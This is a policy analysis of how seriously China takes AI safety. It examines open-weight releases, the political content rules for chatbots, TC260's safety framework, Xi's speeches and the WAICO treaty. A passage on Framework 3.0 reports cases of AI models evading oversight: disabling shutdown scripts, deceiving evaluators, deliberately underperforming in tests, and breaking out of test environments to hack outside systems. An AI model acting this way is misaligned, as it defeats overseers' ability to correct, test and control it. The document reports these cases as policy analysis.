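The companies also faced different pressures to act. The institute links the newer American frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. If Chinese companies mostly wait for instructions, as the reviewers thought, their missing frameworks are evidence about Beijing too. The government has already made companies register chatbots and submit to tests, so it could order a handful of companies to publish thresholds for dangerous models. It apparently hasn't considered public frameworks important enough to require.

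Chinese companies can also say that they have less money and computing power. The chip shortage is real, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the whole Chinese industry is working around it. Thorough safety testing takes a lot of computing, so the shortage is a decent excuse for doing less of it. The testing that Chinese companies still do is therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity, because they give up more to do it.

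A lack of money is a much weaker excuse for failing to publish a framework, which mainly takes a few people's time. Wealth also doesn't explain the grades very well, since xAI is rich and still scored below Z.ai. The state's choices are even harder to explain by a lack of money. Singer noted that the Chinese government announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund around the start of 2025. A few weeks later, the government backed a national safety network with no visible budget.

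### Open-weight models as a test of sincerity

Developers can't recall an open-weight model, and users can train its safeguards away. A government worried about misuse or loss of control would therefore have a reason to restrict the most capable open models.

China would lose a good deal by restricting open releases of its models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on it. Open release also helps China cope with its chip shortage, because users can run the models on their own hardware. Restraint here would therefore be stronger evidence of China's intentions than most of its record, which has required little sacrifice.

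So far the Chinese government has encouraged companies to release their models. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's more advanced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 came out that month, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security.

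On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The next day Xi told the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* concluded that Chinese officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

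The main evidence on the other side is that a Chinese company has publicly delayed a release, citing danger. In August, Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

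Z.ai didn't give up much by delaying the release of the weights, though, because it had already launched the model. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) described cybersecurity as one of the update's main purposes, so Z.ai had deliberately built some of the capability that made the model dangerous. The announcement also advertised the model to customers as nearly as capable as the best American ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary measures with the lasting limits that OpenAI and Anthropic put on access to their strongest cyber models. Even an unwilling company could easily have accepted a two-week delay, so a six-month delay or a decision to keep the weights closed would have been much more convincing.

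Releasing a model's weights is not proof of bad faith, since supporters of open release have respectable arguments. Chinese developers point out that security teams can inspect open models, adapt them and use them for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Fu Ying has argued that openness helps people find problems, while conceding that open models may be easier to misuse. Many American companies also support openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes an open letter in favour of it from more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Meta.

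A government worried about dangerous AI might also let companies release the weights of their best models because it thinks a model six months behind the American frontier adds little danger. But a lagging model with public weights can still add danger, because the older American models it matches mostly stayed on their developers' servers, behind safeguards. The explanation also becomes less plausible as Chinese models catch up, and the gap in hacking ability was already narrow by August.

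CnAISDA's launch document says the world should be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". China doesn't yet seem able to do this with its own models. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, wrote that the country lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where they spread. They proposed a permanent assessment centre and tiers of control, with the highest tier for models that could pose serious threats in the hands of malicious actors. In late October 2026, Concordia AI described China's new export controls on AI as "not the end of open weight".

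Risky Business expects Chinese regulators to restrict the most capable open models eventually, because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party. That would be a real sacrifice and would make the world somewhat safer. But it would be weaker evidence that China accepts limits on AI in general, since a government can restrict what its companies give away and still let them build whatever they like.

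## What do China's leaders and rules mean by AI safety?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Chinese AI companies mostly leave safety to government guidance. If they are right, the companies' safety work depends heavily on what the government means by safety. The rules that bind Chinese developers are mainly about what chatbots tell the public, with political content at the top of the list. Non-binding guidance goes much further, and since September 2026 it has covered AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers or refuse to shut down.

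### One word for safety and security

The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, as in food safety, and security, as in national security. Official translators use both English words. They translate *anquan* as "security" in the name of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), but as "safety" in the title of the committee's AI Safety Governance Framework.

In his WAIC speech in July 2026, Xi asked, roughly, "When algorithms take part in decisions, how can we guarantee *anquan*?" The word can mean safety or security, so a safety researcher could correctly read the question as being about protecting people from powerful machines, and a state security officer could correctly read it as being about protecting the country and the Party. In November a column in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, quoted the question to introduce an argument about cybersecurity.

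The word "controllable" (可控) in the official slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" is just as ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of five specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* translates the slogan's first word as "safe/secure", which is clumsy but probably the most faithful translation.

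It usually helps to know who is speaking. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026, as Caixin reported, he published an essay on governing AI. A summary on the financial site JRJ gives his six risks in order:

1. Political security: hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
2. Cyberattacks: Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase.
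3. Espionage and leaks, including by Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly: other countries use export controls to hold back rivals.
5. Disruption of social order, as opaque algorithms and bad data outpace the law.
6. Changes in warfare.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping human control. The fourth is about China not getting enough AI, rather than about AI being dangerous.

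Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, treats Chen's essay as the clearest evidence that China and the United States are debating different things. Americans argue over safety versus speed, but Lee thinks the main tension in China is between speed and the Party's control over information, data and social order. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing down. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

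Chen's essay can't show what the whole government means by AI safety. His ministry's job is to catch spies and political enemies, so he would start with political security whatever the rest of the leadership feared. An American intelligence chief might well start with foreign influence campaigns for the same reason. One day after the essay appeared, TC260 published a document with a good deal about AI escaping human control.

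### What a chatbot must pass

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) explains that Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The filing system for public chatbots is near the binding end, because a company must meet the CAC's standards before launching a model.

The most important of these standards came into force on 1 November 2025. According to China Media Project, it requires developers to filter their training data and label it by standard methods. They must also build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every kind of content and every language the service offers, and update it at least once a month. The standard also requires safeguards against 31 "main safety and security risks".

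Some of the 31 would look normal in any country, but the top category is violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official list of political and social ideals. It covers threats to national unity, public order and state security, as well as support for terrorists or extremists. These terms can be interpreted broadly. One set of sample questions, co-written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a case of undermining national unity.

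The method is red-teaming, in which developers test whether difficult questions can make their own model misbehave. Western laboratories also do this, but they define misbehaviour differently.

Alex Colville's China Media Project analysis tested three Chinese models by asking them in English for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered no programmes, only assurances that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever gone through a "democratization process".

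Of the seventeen companies that signed safety pledges in December 2024, ten had contributed to the content standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville concludes that when they promised "safety", they already knew the regulator would put political security first, and that they probably understood the word in that sense.

The argument shows convincingly that any Chinese company's idea of safety had to include political content, but it doesn't show that the companies meant nothing else. Any firm that needs the CAC's approval has a reason to help draft the agency's standards, whatever the firm's engineers worry about, and the same pledges promised tests for severe threats.

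Colville's account of what gets a company's attention is better supported. Lee similarly argues that the most immediate danger for a Chinese developer is usually a breach of the content rules, which can jeopardise the business and makes long-term catastrophes hard to prioritise. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found Chinese practitioners occupied mainly with chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright, even after Anthropic's Mythos had put frontier risks back on the diplomatic agenda.

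The CAC also puts a lot of work into enforcement. According to a commentary in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, the regulator reported in September 2026 that a campaign against abuses of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign concentrated on false information and impersonation. Some of this protects ordinary people from fraud, so not all of it is censorship, but none of it concerns whether a model would obey a command to shut down.

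The filing system also applies too late to catch that kind of problem. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises an article in *Science* by Chinese legal experts and industry figures, including people from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article describes rules that focus on companies providing AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A laboratory could therefore train a very dangerous model, and perhaps lose control of it, before anyone had to file anything. The article describes the exemptions as good for innovation but suggests "a more cautious approach" to frontier models.

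### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's framework is the best evidence that official concern goes beyond content. Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared the framework's first two versions in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* and argued that the list of official worries had grown substantially in a year.

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose was to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote a consensus on AI safety, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 was already warning, before the latest models came out, that AI could lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of advanced systems.

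Version 2.0, from September 2025, was much more detailed. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and told developers to keep such sensitive material out of their training data. To address loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first, with humans keeping the final decision. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explanation of the framework for Chinese readers, said it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

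Sheehan and Singer also called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 worried that defects in a base model would spread to everything people built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. It proposed a feeble remedy, asking only for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. Its most striking additions concern how models themselves behave. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to finish a task, acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A separate box describes reported cases:

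- Some models kept working after an order to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores, and hacked into real systems outside.

TC260 doesn't name any of the models, but the last item closely resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face that summer. A Chinese committee concedes very little by describing the misconduct of what are probably American systems. Still, TC260 drew a general conclusion, which applies to Chinese models too, that AI may become harder to control, interrupt and test as it becomes more autonomous.

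The passage on self-improving AI that MIRI found promising is in the preface, where TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance". Sheehan and Singer's account of version 2.0 mentions neither self-improving AI nor models that deceive their testers, so both topics seem to have become much more prominent within a year. Lee notes that the CAC's latest framework recognises AI-related biological risks, as the two earlier versions did.

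Version 3.0 is more specific about open weights than its predecessor. TC260 says users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because a single company sets their rules and outsiders can't audit them. An interviewer on *News 1+1*, a current affairs programme on the state broadcaster CCTV, said the new version draws red lines around downloading and using open models. He described these as restricting the people who use a model rather than the company that releases it.

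### Does the framework bind anyone?

No version of the framework is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told *News 1+1* that regulators can still measure companies against it, and that companies which follow it may win customers' trust. This puts more pressure on companies than a Western reader might expect from "guidance", because the same regulators decide on filings.

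The framework can also lead to firmer rules. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reported that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety group in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

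Not everything in the framework has become a standard or binding rule. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC has not rushed to make new binding rules since those on generative AI, and prefers to exert influence through TC260's annual updates.

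Testing is also a weak point. In CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), Wang Zhiwei, from the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. It's hard to see how a regulator could enforce a rule against deceptive models without regularly testing guardrails.

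Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, because it has led to Chinese standards and because the CAC launched version 2.0 at its own Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. But each version is also published in English, and the first was meant to implement a diplomatic initiative, which is some evidence that TC260 wrote the framework mainly to impress foreigners. If it did, the framework's warnings would be little better than a summit declaration as evidence of China's intentions.

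The same reasoning applies to version 3.0. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, so the release shortly before Xi's visit to Washington need not have been timed for it. According to Xinhua's notice, TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies. A document that bureaucrats, engineers and companies expect to use in their work is better evidence of what China's policy community believes than a speech to diplomats is.

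However, this isn't evidence that China's leaders would slow AI development. In its principles, TC260 calls AI innovation and development the "first priority" and the prevention of safety risks the starting point and end goal. An official could cite that sentence to support almost any decision. The list of "inherent" AI safety risks includes foreign export controls, because these could cut off China's supply of chips and software, so buying more Nvidia chips could count as a safety measure. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

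### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

Before July 2026, Xi's fullest remarks on AI came from closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries. The WAIC speech was public, and Arcesati writes that it contains his first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI. He had given a similar warning at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general. Because he gave that earlier warning to the Party's own leaders and not to foreign guests, it is some evidence that he says similar things at home and abroad.

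In July he linked the danger to AI's "staggering speed", but he did not say who or what might lose control of which systems. Chinese officials and journalists use the term "loss of control" in several ways. Writing in Guangming Daily in September, Li Zhengwei used "extreme loss-of-control risks" for AI agents that attackers hijack and turn against a network. In that case the attackers control the AI instead of its owner. TC260 wrote of loss of control over knowledge of weapons in version 2.0 of the framework. In version 3.0 it used the term both for a single robot going wrong in a warehouse or on a production line and for AI that escapes human control altogether.

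Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems that misbehave. But she doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. One reason is an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. The essay seemed to favour a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power in an age of AI, and someone could worry about that without imagining an AI that resists shutdown.

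Another clue is Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Arcesati suggests that "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, calls Xi's prominent placement of these risks "a subtle but meaningful posture shift", because leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in a list.

The phrase also uses the vocabulary of TC260's framework, which divides AI risks into inherent, application and secondary risks. Inherent risks include deceptive models, but also factual errors, biased data and interrupted chip supplies. Secondary risks include loss of human control and effects on society and the environment. The phrase therefore shows that Xi or his speechwriters knew the framework, but not which of these risks worried him.

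TC260 then borrowed from Xi in turn. Version 3.0 repeats his July formula almost word for word, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. In the preface, TC260 also promises to look for answers to four "questions of the times", evidently the ones Xi had asked in Shanghai. The speech and the new framework are therefore not two independent signs of concern. But TC260's list of deception, refused shutdowns and self-improvement is the most detailed official explanation so far of what Xi's words might cover, and a CAC body would hardly have published it if it thought he meant something quite different.

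The DigiChina contributors also disagree about why the tone changed. Lu argues that Beijing saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to take it seriously as those models approached the frontier. Lu adds that Chinese leaders want to show foreign audiences, especially in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell, that they share the concerns of researchers who call for red lines. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

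Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, predicts more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release, but thinks Xi is not yet ready to give up open source. Outsiders can check this prediction, but stricter rules wouldn't necessarily mean that China's leaders fear AI. In a separate commentary, Schaefer explains tighter regulation and a "willingness to slow model releases" as parts of a decade-long contest over whose AI the developing world will use. A government that expects a long contest can be careful with a single model and still intend to win.

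### A medium-to-low priority

CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, has ranked loss of control against other AI risks. It considered the severity and likelihood of each harm and the maturity of the technology, according to a November 2025 report by Concordia AI. Severe harms that current systems already cause ranked highest. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control connected to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, was a "medium-low" priority. CAICT considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

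This is reasonable, since a ministry with limited money would normally deal first with dangers that already exist. But some precautions take years to develop, and a government that waits until loss of control looks likely may start on them too late. CAICT seems to have recognized this, because it also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The ranking is also a year old. CAICT made it before the break-in at Hugging Face and before adding loss of control to its own benchmark in February 2026, so it might rank the risk higher now. But the report still shows that, when China was already signing international texts on the subject, a major state institution had accepted that humans could lose control of AI and had decided that other things should come first. CAICT also noted that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones look more at whether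 models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values.

### At home and abroad

If safety talk were only for foreigners, it would disappear from domestic documents. It hasn't, but in many of them it changes its subject.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise AI safety. A plenum decision is an instruction to the whole Chinese state, and this one mentions AI safety in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity. A month later Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, explained what the system would involve. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. The misuses he mentioned were leaks of personal information, fake information and intellectual property violations. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models and computing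 power.

TC260 issued the emergency standard in September 2025 as practice guidelines. It covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity. One example of the highest level is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Concordia AI found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control. But the guidelines give companies procedures for suspending a service and reporting serious incidents, which could also be useful in a worse emergency than TC260 had in mind.

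China then amended its Cybersecurity Law, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, and improve ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Weilaiwang's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) ("The smarter AI gets, the more cybersecurity must be online"), a commentary on a Chinese news site, praised Article 20 for giving the national AI development strategy a basis in law. But Article 20 is in a chapter on support and promotion, and according to Concordia AI, it creates no new obligations for developers.

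Chinese officials emphasize human control more when they speak abroad. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control at all times. He also warned about autonomous weapons and terrorists.

| Text | Main audience | Main concerns | Does it cover AI escaping human control? | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
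| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Chinese officials | A system to supervise AI safety | No | Not directly |
| Emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Chinese AI services | Content, data, cyberattacks | No | No |
| Content standard, November 2025 | Chinese AI services | 31 risks, political content first | Not a focus | In effect, through filing |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, January 2026 | Officials and companies | Research, ethics, risk monitoring | No | No new duties |
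| Xi's WAIC speech, July 2026 | Foreign and domestic | Access to AI, human control | Yes | No |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September 2026 | Chinese officials | Political security, cyberattacks, spying | Not among its six headings | No |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Mainly domestic | AI agents, cyberattacks, deception | Yes | No |

Framework 3.0 discusses loss of control and is mainly for Chinese readers, so the table doesn't support the accusation that China raises the subject only with foreigners. The difference between binding and non-binding texts is clearer. The state requires companies to deal with political content, but so far it has mostly advised them to think about losing control of their models.

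That combination fits a government that is worried but unwilling to slow down. So does its response to the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in September 2026 that the world should pace frontier development. Lee reports that the Foreign Ministry called this "fearmongering" in the same month that a committee under the CAC warned about self-improving AI. An analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies. Beijing could refuse such a pause because it might preserve the American lead, and still accept a different plan.

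China could show more willingness by giving itself the legal power to stop a dangerous project. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions. This power would come after a general AI law, which the State Council announced plans for in 2023. Concordia AI found that the legislature no longer treats that law as urgent. The leadership could also leave the new power unused, and it can probably already stop a Chinese laboratory without it. Stopping one because its model was too dangerous would therefore be stronger evidence of China's intentions than passing the law.

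## What does the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan show?

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, has thirteen points. Only one is mainly about safety, and most of the others are about building more AI and spreading it to more countries. This is some evidence against the view that China uses safety language mainly to impress foreigners, because if it did, its proposals to other governments should focus more on safety.

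On the same day, China proposed an international body, which became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It now has a founding treaty and 38 founding members. WAICO is good evidence that China wants to lead international cooperation on AI, but it provides very little evidence about whether China would accept limits on its own models.

### The thirteen points

| Main subject | Points | What they cover |
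|---|---|---|
| Development | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | Innovation, use of AI in industry and government, data, energy |
| Access for poorer countries | 4, 5, 11, 12 | Infrastructure, open-source software, the digital divide, training |
| Standards and rule-making | 8, 13 | Technical standards, exchanges between companies and researchers |
| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, emergency response, data security |

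This sorting is rough, because safety also appears elsewhere in the official text, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Point 5 mentions safety guidelines for open-source communities, point 9 regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and point 12 platforms where countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Point 10 is also the longest of the thirteen, at about a tenth of the text. Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in these passages.

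Hardly any of the Global AI Governance Action Plan is specific enough to check. The plan uses the phrase "we need to" more than twenty times, and "we" seems to mean everyone in the world involved with AI. Its thirteen points never mention China and contain no deadlines, sums of money or risk thresholds. Under point 10, countries should "explore" ways to grade AI by risk and trace AI services, which a government could claim to be doing even if it had done nothing.

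Outsiders can check only a few of the plan's commitments. Point 11 supports two new United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues, though other countries backed it too. Point 10 includes sharing information about AI threats and preparing for emergencies, and the incident channel with the United States is the closest example so far. Outsiders could also see whether a platform for mutual recognition of safety assessments exists, but there is no public sign of one.

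The Action Plan mentions "unprecedented risks" but not catastrophic harm or loss of control, although China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers both. Other people at the conference did raise such dangers. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

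China wouldn't have to give anything up to comply with the plan, but other countries might. Point 2 includes a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which presumably include American chip controls. Point 5 favours the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, but each government could decide for itself what was sensitive.

Concordia AI also pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and that no body had been named to carry it out. A year later, government departments took up parts of it. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a follow-up plan from China's economic planning agency and other departments. Its eight areas include data, computing power, open-source development and applications. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian security think tank ASPI,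 reported that the industry ministry issued its own plan for an ethical governance framework at about the same time, and that the CAC issued an initiative on trustworthy AI agents. So government departments are still acting on the safety half of the 2025 plan, but the planning agency has concentrated on development.

### Li Qiang's speech and the American plan

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the 2025 conference. China did not publish his full speech. According to the official summary, he acknowledged that the risks of AI were attracting wide attention, asked for more agreement on how to balance development with safety, and said that humans should always control AI. He also promised support for developing countries.

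The White House released America's AI Action Plan, under the heading "Winning the Race", a few days before China announced its plan. The American standards institute ANSI noted the timing in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) and saw the Chinese plan as a sign of Beijing's ambition to shape the rules. An opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily called China's proposal "a counterweight" to the American approach.

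The contrast probably suited Beijing, but it doesn't explain the plan. The conference takes place every July, and a government is unlikely to draft thirteen points of diplomatic text in a few days. China was also talking about safety and cooperation before Trump returned to office. Concordia AI observed that Li's main messages were very similar to those in his speech at the 2024 conference.

### From proposal to treaty

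In his speech, Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Xi promoted the idea himself at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025.

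On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 as countries of the Global South, though the term fits Russia poorly. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

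China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Xinhua.

| Feature of WAICO | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members | 38 founding members |
| Charter | Signed; China has ratified it |
| Stated aim | AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" |
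| Main functions | Technical standards, compatible systems, open-source software, training |
| Money | No published budget |
| Powers | None known over companies or member states |
| Safety role | Promoting safe AI and sharing good practice; no known testing or inspection |

The stated aim comes from Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which also calls WAICO an independent body that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. The first three functions come from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a regional communications body that includes several WAICO members. RCC includes "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives but lists no safety functions.

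### What does the cost of an organisation signal?

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the founding agreement a treaty. That makes it more binding in form than any of China's eight commitments. But as far as official accounts show, it commits China to helping run an organisation, not to limiting any AI system.

Economic Daily, a state newspaper, took China's ratification of the treaty within four months as proof of its "sincere willingness and firm commitment". Guo had used the same phrase six days earlier, so the newspaper was repeating an official message. Ratifying quickly was also easy, because China's legislature was unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi had announced in person.

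Hosting the organisation is what Quek called an installment cost, since China will presumably have to help pay for offices, staff and training every year, whether or not WAICO achieves anything. Li's speech alone would have been enough for a headline, but within sixteen months of it China had also found 37 partners, signed a treaty and ratified it. These steps make it hard to argue that China's AI diplomacy is only words.

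But this cost doesn't show whether the government is sincere. A Chinese government willing to accept limits on AI would probably want an organisation like WAICO, but one that wanted customers, allies and a hand in writing technical standards would want it at least as much, and would expect to get some of its money back. The spending therefore shows that China values leadership in this field, which few people doubted.

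Hosting WAICO would be a risk for China, and so much stronger evidence of its intentions, if WAICO could test Chinese models and publish the results, or if the other members could outvote China on a safety rule that applied to Chinese companies.

### The case that China wants shared rules

When WAICO was still a proposal, Nature's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) urged governments to "get on board". It argued that AI models can fail in unpredictable ways and that a global body is in every country's interest. A more cautious Nature news article, *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation*, reported that a binding agreement between governments faced many hurdles, although advocates compared it to the regimes for nuclear power and aviation.

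China's consistency supports the favourable reading. Its leaders have asked for international rules for several years, as MIRI emphasises, and here they built what they had proposed. The 2025 plan also describes the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance. If China wanted only a group of its own, it had little reason to support a UN dialogue that includes the United States. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). However, China has many supporters at the UN, so backing the UN isn't much of a sacrifice.

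Nature's main argument doesn't depend on China's sincerity, because a country could distrust Beijing and still join WAICO to get training and computing power or to have a say in the rules. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society takes a similar position. One interpretation he describes is that WAICO is a rival to the UN, designed to set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN can agree on anything binding. Another is that it complements the UN, because its programme of training, data and computing power closely matches a fund that Guterres has proposed.

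Graylin thinks the first interpretation is "right about intent" and the second is right about substance, and therefore recommends that Western countries engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers, rather than boycott it. This is a good argument for engagement, but Graylin is suspicious of Beijing's motives, so it isn't evidence that those motives are good.

### The case that safety talk serves status and exports

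In an essay for China Media Project replying to Nature, Alex Colville argues that China's leaders see AI mainly as a way to raise the country's standing, and that a reputation for safety helps them do it.

The argument starts with the 2017 national AI plan, in which the State Council put international status first among the benefits of AI and encouraged Chinese companies to expand abroad through the Belt and Road Initiative. Xi later chose a Belt and Road meeting to announce his Initiative on AI governance. China has also set up AI cooperation frameworks through the UN and the BRICS group of emerging economies, and with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Colville predicted in 2025 that WAICO would follow the same template.

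So far the prediction looks right. Common standards, compatible systems and open-source software would all help Chinese companies, whose open models are already popular abroad. In the ASPI newsletter, Colville describes an ASEAN centre in Malaysia, run jointly by a Chinese provincial government and a local company, as a showcase for Chinese AI products and standards and a base for lobbying in private. Xi has promised more AI centres with regional organisations. Colville adds that China will have even more power in WAICO because the other founding members have weaker AI industries.

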